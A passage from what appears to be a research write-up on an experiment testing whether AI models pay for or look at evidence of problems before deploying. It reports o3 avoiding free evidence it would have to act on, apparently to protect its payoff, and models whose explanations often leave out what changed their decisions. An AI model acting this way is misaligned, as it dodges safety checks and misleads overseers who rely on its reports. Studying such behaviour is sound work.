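A higher rate isn't always better, at least in points. If a problem is certain to cause a failure, the report saves 150 points whenever it reveals a problem, so it is worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10%.

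| Chance of a problem | Value of the report | Worth buying at 10 points? | At 30? | At 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | Yes | No | No |
| 40% | 60 | Yes | Yes | Break-even |
| 70% | 105 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a problem would cause a failure less than 40% of the time, deploying is still the best choice after finding it, so the report has no value. It therefore makes sense for models to request the report more often when the possible problem is more serious, and they did. o3 requested it in 15% of cases when the possible problem was negligible and 89% when it was serious. Opus requested it in 85% of cases even when the problem was negligible. This is wasteful if requesting the report loses points, though checking might be reasonable if the model had goals other than points.

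The chance of a problem had less effect. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased requests by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet. Tafveez contrasts this with the models' explanations, nearly all of which compared expected costs and benefits. But a model that maximised its points would also be somewhat insensitive to this chance. If medium and high-severity problems always caused failure, milder ones never did, and the model always took a free report, its requests would rise by only 25 percentage points across the four prices from 0 to 60 points. The prompts don't state how often a problem leads to failure, so the models may have been closer to a sensible policy than the contrast suggests.

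Charging for evidence made the models much less likely to look at it. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked at the evidence when it was free and created no obligations. At a price of 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Tafveez chose many of these scenarios because models had skipped the evidence in them before, so the rates aren't typical.

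The experiment also tested whether models avoid finding out about problems that they would then have to fix, which psychologists call strategic ignorance when people do it. When the evidence was free but models had to fix any problem they found, at the risk of delay or cancellation, o3 sought the evidence 40% of the time, down from 100%. Sonnet's rate fell to 90%, and the other two models stayed at 100%. When Tafveez kept the duty to fix problems but removed the warning about delay and cancellation, o3's rate rose to 86%, which suggests that it was mostly protecting its payoff. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this behaviour, because finding a problem removed the option of deploying anyway, so the evidence was no longer free in Good's sense.

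Models' explanations did not reliably show what had influenced their decisions. Tafveez changed one detail at a time in cases where a model had skipped the evidence. Presenting scattered background records as a possible report reversed 48% to 80% of the decisions, but the models mentioned this change in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. When the probability was increased, Sonnet mentioned the increase in more than 90% of cases but changed its decision in 30%. An overseer who relied on the explanations could therefore miss why an agent didn't check the evidence.

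Once models had the evidence, they mostly used it well. When the evidence warranted a halt, both Claude models always halted, while GPT-5.5 did so 94% of the time and o3 88%. In this experiment, o3 lost more safety by not asking for evidence than by ignoring what it found. However, the setting made asking easy because every prompt stated that evidence might exist, what it would cost and how likely it was to reveal a problem. An agent in real use would first have to notice that it lacked evidence.
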